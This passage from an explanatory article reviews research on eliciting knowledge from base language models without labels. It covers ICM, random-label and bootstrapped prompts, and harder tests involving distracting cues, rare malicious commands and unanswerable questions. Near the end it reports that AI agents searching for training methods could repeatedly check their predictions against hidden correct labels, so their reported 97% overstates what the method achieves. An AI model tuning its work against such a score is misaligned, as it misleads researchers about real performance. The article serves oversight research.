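| Picking the more helpful and harmless of two responses (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

ICM's win on Alpaca is less impressive than it looks because the human training labels it beat were noisy. Each of those labels came from one crowd worker, while each test label was the majority view of four people.

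A fourth task is closer to the real problem because the model is better at it than people are. The task is to pick which of two blog posts a man wrote, and the correct answers are known because the bloggers had stated their gender. Five human annotators got 60% right. The model got about 80% right when prompted with ICM labels, the same as with correct labels, and did worse with the annotators' labels.

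Wen and colleagues also checked whether the models were insensitive to wrong labels. They added random errors to correct labels until these were only as accurate as the ICM labels. In long few-shot prompts, the ICM labels worked substantially better than the corrupted ones. The researchers suspect that ICM labels fit the model's understanding of the task. If so, many of the wrong ICM labels are mistakes the model would make anyway, so they do little to confuse it but can't correct it either.

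The method fails when the intended task depends on a criterion the model wouldn't apply on its own. Wen and colleagues built pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and told the model only to judge which was better. ICM did no better than guessing. Anthropic, where most of the team worked, also lists long inputs as a limitation, because many examples have to fit into one prompt. For long inputs, the team developed a variant that uses fine-tuning instead of few-shot prompts.

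Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to moral judgements, using four models and three benchmarks, and it outperformed all the base models and chatbots they compared it with. Such benchmarks generally record what people judge to be right, so this result shows that a model can reproduce human moral views without labels, but not whether it would give better ones.

### Random labels and recycled predictions

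Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, tested which parts of ICM produced its results. On the same datasets, they measured how much each simpler method closed the accuracy gap between prompts with no examples and prompts with many correct ones.

The simplest prompts had a few examples with random labels, half "True" and half "False". On the three main datasets, two such examples recovered 53–93% of the gap. On Alpaca, a prompt with one randomly labelled example scored within one point of a prompt with correct labels. On GSM8K, prompts with four randomly labelled examples scored about 61%, roughly ten points higher than with no examples, while prompts with 16 correctly labelled examples scored about 68%.

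As in the classification tests by Min and colleagues, these gains must come from the format and the kind of task. Sometimes correct labels don't improve accuracy any further. *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) gave a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model carefully selected examples from two sentiment tests. Accuracy was about 0.895 on one and 0.742 on the other, whether the labels were correct, random or predicted by a model.

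Shrivastava and colleagues then tried bootstrapping, which reuses a model's predictions as labels. The model first labels some examples without seeing any demonstrations. Those labels are used in eight-example prompts, and the predictions from these prompts are used as labels in a final prompt with 128 examples. Each prompt contains equal numbers of "True" and "False" labels.

Between rounds, they also made the predictions consistent with one another. For each maths problem, they took the answer from the solution with the highest truth score, then marked every solution with that answer right and the rest wrong. Bootstrapping with this step recovered 83–100% of the gap. ICM's compute-heavy search therefore seems largely unnecessary on these datasets, although bootstrapping probably also makes the labels easier to predict from one another.

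On the blog posts, random labels lowered accuracy well below the score with no examples. In this replication, the model got about 75% right with no examples and 78% with many correctly labeled ones, so there was little to gain from examples. The model could apparently do the task already, and the random labels may only have interfered. After one round of bootstrapping, accuracy matched that with correct labels.

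### Problems with the comparison

One of ICM's best results, on TruthfulQA, relies on the benchmark's correct labels. Each question comes with several proposed answers, and ICM's consistency rule requires two answers to get the same label if the benchmark labels them the same. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and four of the proposed answers are London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The benchmark marks all four false, so the algorithm must label them all true or all false. If the model is confident that one is false, the rule makes the other three labels correct too. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the rule to make their results comparable, so their own TruthfulQA results that use it have the same flaw.

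The prompts used by Wen and colleagues also ended in a space, which matters because Llama's tokens usually include the space before a word. After "The capital of France is", a model continues with "Paris", but with an extra space at the end, it continued with "1300KM from Spain". Removing the space improved accuracy slightly for prompts with no examples and more for prompts with randomly labeled examples, so the original comparison probably understated how well these simpler prompts work.

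Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results with its published code, even after confirming the settings with the original team. Other researchers told them of similar problems. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog posts, it peaked at about 65% and fell to 60%. Stopping at the peak would have helped, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

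ICM is also slow, because every step recomputes the probability of each existing label. Labelling n examples takes at least about n²/2 runs of the model, or nearly 33,000 for 256 examples. This took hours on four high-end processors, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes.

The simple methods fall behind fine-tuning on correct labels when there is more training data. Wen and colleagues used about 2,000 training examples per dataset. With about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels improved accuracy by a further ten points or so. Fine-tuning on labels from the simple methods mostly didn't improve accuracy further, and in some cases accuracy collapsed to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that larger training runs teach the model something new, which its own labels can't do. They didn't test ICM itself at this size.

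### Three harder tests

All of these datasets favoured methods without labels. Each had roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers, every question had an answer, and no other feature of the text stood out more than whether it was true. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these advantages one at a time. Using base versions of Llama 3.1, they compared several kinds of probe with prompts that had no examples, examples with random labels, or examples with bootstrapped labels.

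The first test made a feature other than truth stand out. The researchers showed the model one right and one wrong solution to a maths problem and added a sentence such as "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is 5", with the professor agreeing with one of the solutions at random. Most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. Most stayed within five points of their normal accuracy when one solution had odd punctuation instead, and within two points when one was in a different tense.

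The same thing happened with features that were already in the text. LIAR contains political statements labelled for factual accuracy and political leaning, and Canavan and colleagues used a version in which the two are unrelated. When the model was asked whether a statement was factually correct, its answers matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels with all three kinds of prompt. Only a method that combined many probes avoided this. In another test, the task was to identify sexually explicit online comments. Bootstrapped prompts were the only method whose answers clearly matched the labels for explicitness better than those for toxicity, so bootstrapping can sometimes find the intended feature even when another is more obvious.

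The second test was to spot malicious sequences of computer commands when 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe. The score is again the chance of ranking a pair correctly, here a safe sequence above a malicious one. None of the prompts without correct labels scored above 0.75. A probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter one.

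Bootstrapping seems especially ill-suited to such data. Suppose a tester draws 512 examples, 99% of them safe, and builds a 128-example prompt with equal numbers of each label, as Shrivastava and colleagues did. The prompt needs 64 examples labelled "malicious", but only about five of the 512 are malicious, so at least 59 of those labels would be wrong.

In a shorter account, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the same researchers report that performance on the commands was low even with equal numbers of safe and malicious sequences, partly because the methods picked up features such as length.

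In the third test, half the questions had no right answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give the maths solutions very high or very low truth scores and the opinions scores in between. They measured this as

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

G is the set of maths scores, and X is an equal mixture of maths and politics scores. If the two sets have the same distribution, the result is 50%. If they have the same average but the variance is 4 for maths and 0.2 for politics, the result is 2/2.1, or about 95%.

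Every method without labels on the test questions, including the prompts, scored below 60%. Some still separated right from wrong maths solutions well, scoring above 0.8 on the ranking measure. Bootstrapped prompts were among the methods that did well on maths but were overconfident on politics, where they marked all the liberal answers as correct, a failure that the maths results alone would not have revealed.

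No method did well on all three tests, including new methods that combined several probes or added labelled examples from an easier task. The researchers acknowledge that some of the datasets are artificial, especially the mixture of maths and politics. But professors' opinions, rare malicious code and questions without answers would all occur in a model's practical use.

Better methods may exist. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for ways to train a strong model with labels from a much weaker one. On a test of chat preferences, the best of four existing methods, one of them unsupervised, recovered 23% of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. The agents' best method recovered 97%. But the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see a score computed from the correct labels. That score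 isn't available where the labels are unknown, so the 97% overstates what such a search could achieve there. One of the agents' other top methods brought no clear improvement when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data.

### Why the model's own labels can make things worse

Examples help show a model which question it should answer. Given a set of claims, the question could be whether each claim is true or whether most people believe it. These questions have the same answer for most claims and differ only for common misconceptions and truths that few people accept.

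To illustrate the effect of different labels with invented numbers, suppose a prompt starts with odds of 2 to 1 in favour of "most people believe it" and has three examples on which the two questions disagree. A label has a probability of 0.9 under a question it fits and 0.1 under one it doesn't.

- If the model labels those examples itself, it will probably follow common belief. Each label then multiplies the odds by 9, which brings them to 1,458 to 1.
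- Random labels point one way about as often as the other, so on average the odds stay near 2 to 1.
- Correct labels divide the odds by 9 each time, which leaves them at about 1 to 365.

Correct labels on any number of other claims would not change the odds, because they fit both questions equally well. To steer the model towards the truth, the tester would have to label some of the disputed claims correctly, which nobody can do if the overseers share the misconception. Bootstrapping is the worst choice in this example, because it turns a slight preference into near certainty.

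This also limits what the theory behind these methods can guarantee. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that ICM, bootstrapping and some related methods all favour the set of answers that is most likely as a whole under the pretrained model. It considers this a sensible safeguard against overfitting, since no other available model approximates the data as well. But a model pretrained on human writing may well assign a higher probability to a widespread human error than to the truth. Shrivastava and colleagues likewise see no strong reason to expect their methods to bring out superhuman knowledge, because some consistent and salient human beliefs may be wrong.

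The results on TruthfulQA are some evidence against this worry, since its questions are about misconceptions and ICM still came within about a point of correct labels. However, the consistency rule revealed some of the answers. People have also already corrected TruthfulQA's misconceptions in writing, so the model has probably seen the corrections, and an error that nobody has noticed would be a harder case.

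In the Greek exercise, the model may have answered the wrong question even though no misconception was involved. The challenge's organiser suspects that Opus 4.6 was imitating an English speaker learning Ancient Greek, who would find accents hard, but had no way to test this. If so, demonstrations written by a learner would probably have made the model's answers worse, and only someone who knew the accents could have written better ones.

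A tester can look for some of these failures without labels. With the maths problems, for instance, the tester can ask each question twice and have the professor endorse a different solution each time. If the model's judgement changes with the professor's, it is following the professor rather than judging the maths. This works only for features that the tester has thought of and can change. A belief that runs through the training data is much harder to vary, and the tester wouldn't check for one they didn't suspect.
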